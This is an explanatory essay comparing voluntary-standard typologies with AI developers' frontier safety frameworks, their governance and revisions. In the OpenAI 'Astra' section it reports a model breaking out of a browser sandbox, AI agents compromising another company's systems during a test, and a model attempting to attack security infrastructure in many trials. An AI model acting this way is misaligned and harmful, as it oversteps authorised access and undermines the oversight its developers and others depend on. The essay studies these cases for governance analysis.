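# First-, second- and third-party voluntary standards and where AI safety frameworks fit

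## What do first-, second- and third-party mean in voluntary standards?

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements that a company adopts without being legally obliged to. Clothing brands, for example, adopt standards on child labour in their suppliers' factories, and timber companies adopt standards on how they fell trees. Researchers call this private governance, because bodies other than governments do the governing. They commonly sort the standards by who is responsible for them: the company itself (first-party), an industry association (second-party) or an independent body (third-party). The developers of the most capable AI models now publish their own safety frameworks, which are rules for how they will test a model for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. Where these frameworks fit depends on what the three labels mean, and the people who use them professionally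 don't all define them the same way.

"Voluntary" means only that the law does not require compliance. A large brand can still make its code a condition of doing business, and a small factory that depends on the brand's orders then has little choice but to accept it.

### The typology from supply-chain research

The most common version in the study of private governance comes from work on global supply chains. Mayer and Gereffi summarise it in *Regulation and Economic Globalization* and credit it to a 2001 article by Gereffi, Ronie Garcia-Johnson and Erika Sasser. Their first-party example is the American jeans maker Levi Strauss, which announced a code of conduct in 1991 and cited its provisions on forced and child labour as grounds for not buying from China. Nike, Reebok, The Gap and others soon had codes too. These codes had little credibility with outsiders because each firm monitored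 its own compliance with the rules it had announced. Second-party codes came from trade associations, which wrote rules for their members; the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the standard example. Under third-party certification, an external group, often a non-governmental organisation (NGO), monitored compliance with provisions that particular firms or industries had adopted, through a mechanism that the monitored firms did not control.

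Suppose a timber company wants buyers to believe that it leaves a strip of uncut trees along every stream. It can adopt a first-party code by writing the rule into its own forest policy, having its own foresters check the streams and publishing the result. It can adopt a second-party standard by joining a timber association whose code requires every member to leave the strips. Or it can use a third-party standard, under which a certifier that neither the company nor its customers control checks for the strips and issues a certificate if they are there.

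The three types can be ranked by independence. Mayer and Gereffi describe their history partly in that order, with company codes first, then trade association codes, then outside certification. The ranking is a way to classify schemes, and the definitions don't imply that a less independent scheme will become more independent over time.

The typology also uses two different criteria. Company codes and association codes differ mainly in who wrote the rules, but Mayer and Gereffi classify a scheme as third-party when an outside group monitors the rules, which may still be the company's own. Much of the confusion about particular schemes starts with this inconsistency.

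### The standards bodies' definition

Engineers, auditors and product testers learn a different vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standard 17000, which defines the terms for "conformity assessment", or showing that something meets stated requirements. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), applies the three labels to the checking, regardless of who wrote the rules. The thing being checked, which may be a product, a process or a whole organisation, is called the "object".

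- A first-party activity is one that the provider of the object performs, or the organisation that is itself the object.
- A second-party activity is one performed by someone with "a user interest in the object", such as a purchaser or a prospective customer.
- A third-party activity is one performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

These definitions are not new. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, carries almost the same wording from the 2004 edition. Two notes in the current text make clear that being an outsider is not enough to make an assessor a third party. If a company hires an outside consultant to carry out an internal audit, and the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control, the audit is still first-party. If a purchaser sends a hired auditor to inspect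 a supplier, the audit is still second-party.

The two vocabularies can therefore put the same audit in different classes. If a clothing brand inspects a supplier's factory against the brand's own code, Mayer and Gereffi would call the code first-party because the brand wrote the rules and monitors compliance. ISO/IEC would call the inspection a second-party audit because the brand buys what the factory makes. If a trade association inspects one of its members, supply-chain researchers would call that second-party, but the association is not the member's customer, and ISO/IEC has no class specifically for it. Its ISO/IEC class would depend on who controls the inspectors. The inspection looks first-party if the member can direct them, and could qualify as third-party if they are independent of the member and of users' interests.

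Mayer and Gereffi's typical third party is an NGO monitor, but ISO/IEC lists consumer advocacy organisations among the bodies that may represent a user interest, along with regulators that apply product laws in the public interest. An inspection by either could therefore count as second-party, even if the inspectors were hostile to the company.

Trade usage does not settle what "second-party" means. CleanLink's *Differentiating One Green Label From Another*, an article for buyers of cleaning products, describes second-party seals as those created by an industry association, which matches the researchers' usage. But a purchasing manager with an auditing background would take the same phrase to mean their own inspections. The simplest remedy is to reserve "second-party standard" for an association's rules and call a buyer's inspections a "buyer's audit".

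### The separate jobs behind a certificate

Both vocabularies use a single label, such as "third-party", to cover several jobs. In *Harnessing Consumer Power* (2004), Pooja Seth Parikh, then a staff attorney at the Environmental Law Institute, divides certification into five: setting standards, assessing against them, issuing a seal or label, accrediting certifiers and monitoring afterwards. The list should also include who pays.

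The standard-setter writes and amends the requirements. It can be the company, a trade association, an NGO, a government or an international body. Both the choice of standard-setter and the type of standard affect what a certificate can mean. Parikh separates performance standards, which fix a level of results, from systems standards, which require a company to have certain management procedures but set no minimum result. Two companies can therefore hold the same systems certificate and get very different results. If the timber standard requires a written procedure for protecting streams, a company with an excellent procedure and bare stream banks might pass.

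The assessor checks whether the company meets the requirements. The company can do this itself, and Parikh points out that a seal on a product often reflects only a self-declared claim. ISO/IEC calls a statement of conformity a declaration when it comes from the provider and a certification when it comes from a third party. It has no term for a statement from the buyer, perhaps because a satisfied buyer can buy the product without issuing one.

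The company being assessed very often pays the assessor. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, payment alone does not turn a third-party audit into a first-party one, because independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. But a certifier that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to keep those clients. Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, a background paper for a US National Research Council workshop, notes that even third-party certifiers can be self-interested.

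Accreditation is the usual answer to doubts about the certifier. A higher body examines the assessors and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. ISO/IEC allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from sources such as governments, contracts, market acceptance and the scheme owner. Parikh described how the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) divided the roles of setting standards, certifying and accrediting. Working groups drew up national or regional standards, with environmental, social and economic interests each holding a third of the vote. Instead of certifying forests itself, the council accredited separate organisations to assess, certify and monitor them, and it oversaw those organisations' decisions.

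Accreditation only moves the question of trust up a level, because someone must also vouch for the accreditor. Mayer and Gereffi ask who certifies the certifiers and draw an answer from Shana Starobin and Erika Weinthal's research on kosher food. According to that research, kosher certification works because it relies on close-knit communities that predate the label and on watchful consumers. Few other schemes can rely on anything similar.

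In ISO/IEC's terms, the body that issued a certificate can suspend it temporarily or withdraw it, for instance because the company no longer meets the requirements. An assessor who only reports what they found has no certificate to suspend or withdraw.

Of these jobs, writing the rules and checking compliance matter most for classifying a scheme. For the timber company, a first, second or third party could do each job, which gives nine combinations, while the ladder has three rungs.

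| Who writes the standard | The company checks | The industry association checks | An independent body checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company** | Own foresters report on the company's own policy | Association reviews whether the member kept its own policy | Outside auditor tests the company against its own policy |
| **The industry association** | Member declares that it meets the association's code | Association inspects its members | Outside certifier audits members against the association's code |
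| **An outside body** | Company declares that it meets an NGO's standard | Association checks members against an NGO's standard | Accredited certifier audits the company against an NGO's standard |

The familiar ladder runs along the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, but real schemes can fall off the diagonal. For example, a company that keeps its own forest policy but hires an independent auditor moves right without moving down. If the policy calls for a strip one metre wide, even a scrupulous auditor's clean report confirms only that the strip is one metre wide. Mayer and Gereffi's third-party type includes this case, since the outside group may be monitoring a firm's own provisions.

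A company can also adopt an outside standard and still judge its own compliance. The National Research Council's *Certification's Place in the Toolbelt* (2010) lists a producer's self-certification to an industry or NGO standard among the tools that participants in the same workshop identified, separately from third-party certification and accredited certification. A timber company that adopts a demanding NGO standard and declares its own compliance has moved down the table but not across. Its rules are better, but outsiders know no more than before about whether it follows them.

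### Why independence should matter

The argument for outside checking starts with consumers and campaigners, who, as Mayer and Gereffi put it, "cannot directly observe business practices". Finding out takes money and effort, and everyone benefits once one person has done it, so few people have reason to do it themselves.

Matus connects this to the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are good and buyers do not. In his model no cars are sold, because buyers will not pay a good car's price for what may be a bad one. Car buyers can at least learn a car's quality by driving it. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products with qualities that stay hidden even after use. Wood is an example, because a plank from a stripped stream bank is as sound as any other, so using it does not reveal how the forest was treated.

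In an invented example, buyers would pay $10 more per load for timber if they were sure that the company had left the strips, and leaving them costs the company $6 per load. Claiming to have left them costs nothing, so every company makes the claim. If half the companies are telling the truth and buyers cannot tell which, the claim is worth about $5 to a buyer. Every company then earns an extra $5 per load, but the honest ones spend $6 to get it. Honest companies therefore stop leaving the strips, and as the share of true claims falls, so does the premium. Matus calls a certification with lax standards or no monitoring "cheap talk", and describes how firms that have invested nothing can free-ride on the claims of those that have, until consumers trust none of them.

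Now let buyers trust a certificate enough to pay the full premium. Write *P* for the premium, *c* for the cost of the practice, *q* for the chance that a false claim comes to light and *L* for what a company loses on exposure, over and above the premium. An honest company gains *P* − *c*. A dishonest one can expect (1 − *q*)*P* − *qL*. Both pay the certifier's fee, so it drops out of the comparison. Honesty pays better when

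*q*(*P* + *L*) > *c*.

A claim is informative to the extent that it would be expensive to make falsely. If the exposure loss is $3 and the chance of detection is three in four, the left side is $9.75, which is more than the $6 cost, so a company does better to leave the trees standing. If the chance of detection is one in four, the left side is only $3.25, and the company does better to lie.

Independence affects *q*, the chance that someone finds a breach and outsiders hear of it. A company's own foresters may be better than any visitor at finding bare stream banks, but their employer decides what happens to the finding. The power to withdraw a certificate affects *L*.

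The same inequality shows why independence is neither sufficient nor always necessary. An independent inspector can have a low *q*. Matus mentions suppliers that keep underage workers away on inspection days and bring them back afterwards. Self-declared promises can be reliable where outsiders have another way to check the conduct. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. The companies set their own goals and reported their own progress, with no penalty for failure. According to Matus, participants beat their goals, and the agency reached its target of a 50 per cent cut by 1995 a year early. The law already required these firms to report emissions of the same chemicals, so outsiders could compare their claims with mandatory filings. Companies that expected to do well may also have been the readiest to join, which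 would weaken the result as evidence for self-declaration.

### What a seal tells a buyer

The distinction has practical consequences for anyone who relies on a seal, and American consumer protection law provides precise examples. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, publishes the Green Guides on environmental marketing. The guides are advisory, as PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing* explains, but the FTC can act against claims that break the law on deception. The section on seals, *Certifications and seals of approval* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses imaginary products as examples.

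A paint maker puts a "GreenLogo" seal on its own paint. Buyers will probably assume that an independent expert awarded the seal, so it is deceptive unless the maker clearly states that it awarded the seal to itself and which specific benefits the seal covers. A lighting manufacturer displays the emblem of an "EcoFriendly Building Association" to which it belongs. The association has never evaluated the lights, and the emblem is deceptive unless the manufacturer discloses this.

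When a trade association certifies a product, the FTC considers who wrote the standard and who applies it, as well as the association's name. Buyers can't tell from the name "American Institute of Degradable Materials" that it is an industry body. Its certificate is probably still acceptable if the product meets the separate rules on degradability claims, because a voluntary consensus standards body wrote the standard and an independent auditor applies it. A seal from the "Forest Products Industry Association" is probably acceptable because buyers can tell from the name that the industry is vouching for itself.

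The FTC treats one "Certified Non-Toxic" seal as deceptive because buyers will assume the certifier is independent, when industry members can veto any change to the standards it applies. Those standards come from a consensus body, and the certifier has the right expertise and a board made up mostly of people from outside the industry. The scheme would therefore appear to belong at the bottom right of the table above, but the veto moves it up a row. The FTC does not object to a reasonable certification fee. A paper company that pays one to a non-profit association need not disclose it, because consumers expect certification to cost money. This judgment covers only whether the fee misleads buyers, not whether fees make certifiers lenient.

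Some real cases resemble the imaginary ones. Ecobaby, a mattress seller, advertised the seal of the National Association of Organic Mattress Industry. According to the FTC (2013), Ecobaby ran the association and awarded the seal to its own products without objective standards. The paint company Benjamin Moore used a "Green Promise" seal, and its competitor Muralo used one called "Eco Assurance". The FTC (2017) objected that the companies had awarded themselves these seals without adequately disclosing it. The FTC's final orders let the companies use such seals if they disclose whose seals they are.

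A business called Tested Green sold certifications that only appeared to come from an independent third party. HBSDealer's *FTC halts phony green agency* reported that more than 100 customers paid $189.95 for a "Rapid" certification or $549.95 for a "Pro" one, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that no testing ever took place. Two supposedly independent associations endorsed the certificates, but the FTC found that Tested Green's owner owned and operated both.

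American rules mostly require disclosure, so a company may endorse itself if it says that it is doing so. The European Union is stricter about sustainability labels. Directive 2024/825 prohibits them unless they are based on a certification scheme or backed by a public body, according to the European Commission's summary, *Directive (EU) 2024/825 empowering consumer green transition*. The directive defines a certification scheme as third-party verification on publicly available terms, according to the law firm Vedder's *ECGT Guidance Document*. The rules took effect in late September 2026. Almost half of the 230 ecolabels on the EU market had very weak verification procedures or none, according to a figure cited in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups.

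## Are AI companies' safety frameworks first-party codes?

AI companies' safety frameworks are largely first-party codes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own framework for severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their own executives and committees decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic has also agreed to some outside checking, so "first-party" describes its rules better than it describes how compliance is checked.

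### From a named risk to a release decision

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The company names a severe risk, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need for the risk to become serious, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards that the framework specifies for that threshold and then decides whether to release the model. By writing this down early, the company commits itself before it has a finished product to sell.

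OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

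Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It decides in advance which score suggests a model may have reached a threshold, and it can follow up with slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

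The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

### One threshold in practice

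OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has been tested in practice. A model reaches the threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

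On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that designation.

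Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these flaws, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

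The company then had to guard against malicious users and the model itself. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI's agents had recently compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI tested for danger from the model itself. It gave models very hard tasks with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

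OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's precautions included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also estimates that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity monitored. A framework with consequences like these is more than a public relations exercise, although OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident.

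But it is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its framework. For a Critical cyber model, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards only for the High level. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August restarted a large training run after putting new security requirements in place. Those requirements may have supplied the missing Critical standard, or OpenAI may have needed to stop more work than it did. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, so nobody else had the authority to decide whether it had complied.

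The refusal rate raises a similar problem. The framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. In its September announcement, OpenAI indicated that Astra's rate of 91.5 per cent was enough, but did not explain why or say what rate Astra had needed to reach.

### Who decides, and who can look

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, has a say in some decisions.

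| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote it** | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Who can amend it** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends changes; company leadership decides |
| **Who judges whether a model has reached a threshold** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' risks | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision |
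| **Who outside sees the evidence** | The public gets a redacted report; outside reviewers get a nearly complete one in certain cases | The public gets results for major releases, sometimes redacted; outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| **What follows a breach** | Internal investigation and correction; the board hears of confirmed cases that involve a material safety risk; telling the public is optional | Internal investigation and correction |

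Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design. In the September 2025 version, the company sets "critical capability levels" and tests its models against them. Before general release, its own governance bodies decide whether the argument for a model's safety is adequate. If a model reaches one of the levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. The company can amend the framework, and the document gives no outside body the power to penalise it for a breach.

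Outsiders have limited access to Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree and the published version omits too much for a reader to judge the company's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, the main check on the redactions is internal, since at least 200 employees receive the complete report and can object if the public version is misleading.

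Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a fine, a suspension or any other outside sanction to a breach of its framework. In the timber example, honesty depended partly on *L*, what a company loses if someone exposes a false claim. For these frameworks, that loss has to come from other sources, such as customers, employees, the press or the law.

Anthropic has been unusually frank about its own lapses. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company reported that it had missed a three-month deadline for its most recent tests by three days. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months because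 the short interval had led to rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but the same company had broken the rule, reported the breach, judged how much it mattered and relaxed the rule.

### What the revisions changed

Companies revise these documents often, and the most important change is in what they promise to do if their rivals are less careful. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

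Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It describes this as a collective action problem. In its view, if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models.

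Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
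- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so. The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Trust must approve it. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must use the Risk Report to compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

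The rewrite also added obligations, including the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The roadmaps set public goals for improving safety, though the company says these are not hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company promised to disclose the existence of every redaction.

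Other changes reduced what the policy required. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, because it thought capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to withstand. It argued that the relevant misuse was more likely to come from users getting around a model's protections than from an employee stealing the model. In July 2026 it stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

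OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards conditional in April 2025. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI therefore has a minimum standard, which Anthropic's scenarios lack, but that minimum is lower when the rival's safeguards are weaker.

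*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The revision made AI self-improvement a tracked category and required safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, without thresholds, and removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The company said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

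In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's original framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz put OpenAI's argument to the company's o3 model and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least to the research list. Five months later, Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, added a capability level for harmful manipulation.

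Another critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was more positive about the new structure and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's unexplained pass mark suggests this criticism was fair.

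In August 2026, OpenAI called for an approach that extends beyond the current framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on rules to that effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

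### What a score can measure

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). Researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve developers had published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies had promised to write them. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how each company said it would identify, analyse and reduce risks, and govern the whole process. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

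Scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The gap between these best practices and the median company was largest in governance (75 against 20 per cent) and smallest in risk analysis (39 against 17 per cent), where even the best practices were poor.

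Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For loss of control over AI systems, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer.

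Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept wide discretion. Many wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and they often did not make clear who had the final decision. Several measured their risks against their competitors', which the researchers warned could let standards weaken across the industry. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

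The researchers acknowledge that a young industry was likely to score badly against practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, that scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34 per cent applies to the old version.

The larger limitation is that a document can't show what a company does. Readers of Anthropic's first policy could not have learned from it that the company would finish its tests three days late. Scoring a document can also miss precautions a company takes. A score for OpenAI's 2025 framework could not have captured the company's two-week training pause after a security incident. A company might improve its score by hiring a better writer, while a cautious company with a vague policy would score badly. The *International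 AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain.

### How far outside comment changes the label

The rules in these frameworks are first-party, no matter who checks them. Companies borrow from one another, but each chooses what to borrow and can later drop it. For example, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for tracking a risk.

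Oversight by an internal board is still first-party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a check is first-party if the organisation under scrutiny carries it out, and a company's directors are part of the organisation. OpenAI's directors can overrule the chief executive, and Anthropic's Trust can order a review that the executives don't want. These powers are useful protections against one person's hasty decisions. The Trust is harder to classify because it has power over the board, but it is still part of the company's governance and makes no separate public finding on whether Anthropic has followed the policy.

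A framework can also remain first-party when the company invites experts to advise it. OpenAI may ask specialists for an opinion, which its Safety Advisory Group considers along with other evidence. The specialists are advising on the company's decision, much like an outside consultant who conducts an internal audit, which ISO/IEC still counts as first-party.

Anthropic's external reviewers have more independence. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and Anthropic wants people whose reputation gives them a reason to be candid. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Their review goes well beyond a consultant's private advice, but it isn't certification, because they comment on the quality of the company's reasoning and have no certificate to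 refuse. Their comments may also come late, since they have 30 days to respond to a report that the chief executive has already approved. Anthropic says it hopes to complete the review before the board and the Trust see the report, and that it may later require this.

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This moves part of the policy towards the top right corner of the table of nine combinations above, where an independent body tests a company against its own rules. Mayer and Gereffi might call that third-party if the company did not control the process. However, the reviewer does not assess whether the procedures made the models safer, and the company can still rewrite the rules.

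Under their published terms, the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are first-party in both their rules and their checks, with some outside advice and testing. Anthropic's framework has first-party rules and a mixture of internal and external checks. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

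### Why let companies write their own rules?

One reason is speed. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace few legislatures or standards committees could match. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, it immediately required monitoring of every use of the model with tools, and it announced the conclusion the next day. If an outside standard had named ExploitBench as the official test, the standards body would have had to find a harder one after Astra's perfect score. In the meantime, OpenAI would have either held the model back or, worse, gone ahead with it.

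Companies can also move slowly when nobody requires them to act quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described changes to the framework as future work.

Technical knowledge is probably the stronger argument. The developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who understand both. Even they find the thresholds hard to write. Anthropic wants one of its thresholds to capture the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in what AI can do, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again to cover a case in which AI contributed a great deal but overall progress did not speed up. If an outside body had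 fixed the wording in February, it would have chosen a definition that Anthropic soon found inadequate. This is a good reason to involve the companies in drafting, but it gives them no special claim to judge whether they have complied.

Self-written codes also leave room to experiment. Anthropic points out that there are no established organisations or procedures for reviewing a Risk Report, so it is trying out such reviews before anyone knows what a good requirement would be. Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company adopts a measure, its competitors find it harder to call it impractical. According to GovAI, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

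Others can learn from these experiments only if they know what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and publishes a log of the differences, so anyone can see that "all regular-clearance staff" became "at least 200 employees".

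## Where do the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum fit?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks by May 2024, when a larger group of companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish one each. These Seoul commitments are closer to a joint promise to hold first-party codes than to a second-party standard, although the companies made them together. The companies agreed on what a framework should cover, but each one sets its own limits and no outside body checks whether it stays within them.

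The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by six AI developers, is the closest the industry has to an association that could set a second-party standard. So far it has described its members' practices without making any of them compulsory.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included most of the big American developers as well as companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the idea to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

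The promises fall under three outcomes, which appear in full in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents:

- **Managing risk.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. They also set out how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one.
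- **Accountability.** Companies keep to those promises and give named roles and enough resources to the work.
- **Transparency.** Companies tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, unless doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

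To show that it had done this, each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The companies' strictest promise is that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for cases where a rival is less careful.

How much this restrains a company depends on where it puts the threshold. Suppose one company decides that a model is intolerable if it helps a biology student make a known virus more dangerous, and another decides that a model is intolerable only if it can design a new pandemic virus without help. Both can keep the promise, but the second could release many models that the first would have to hold back.

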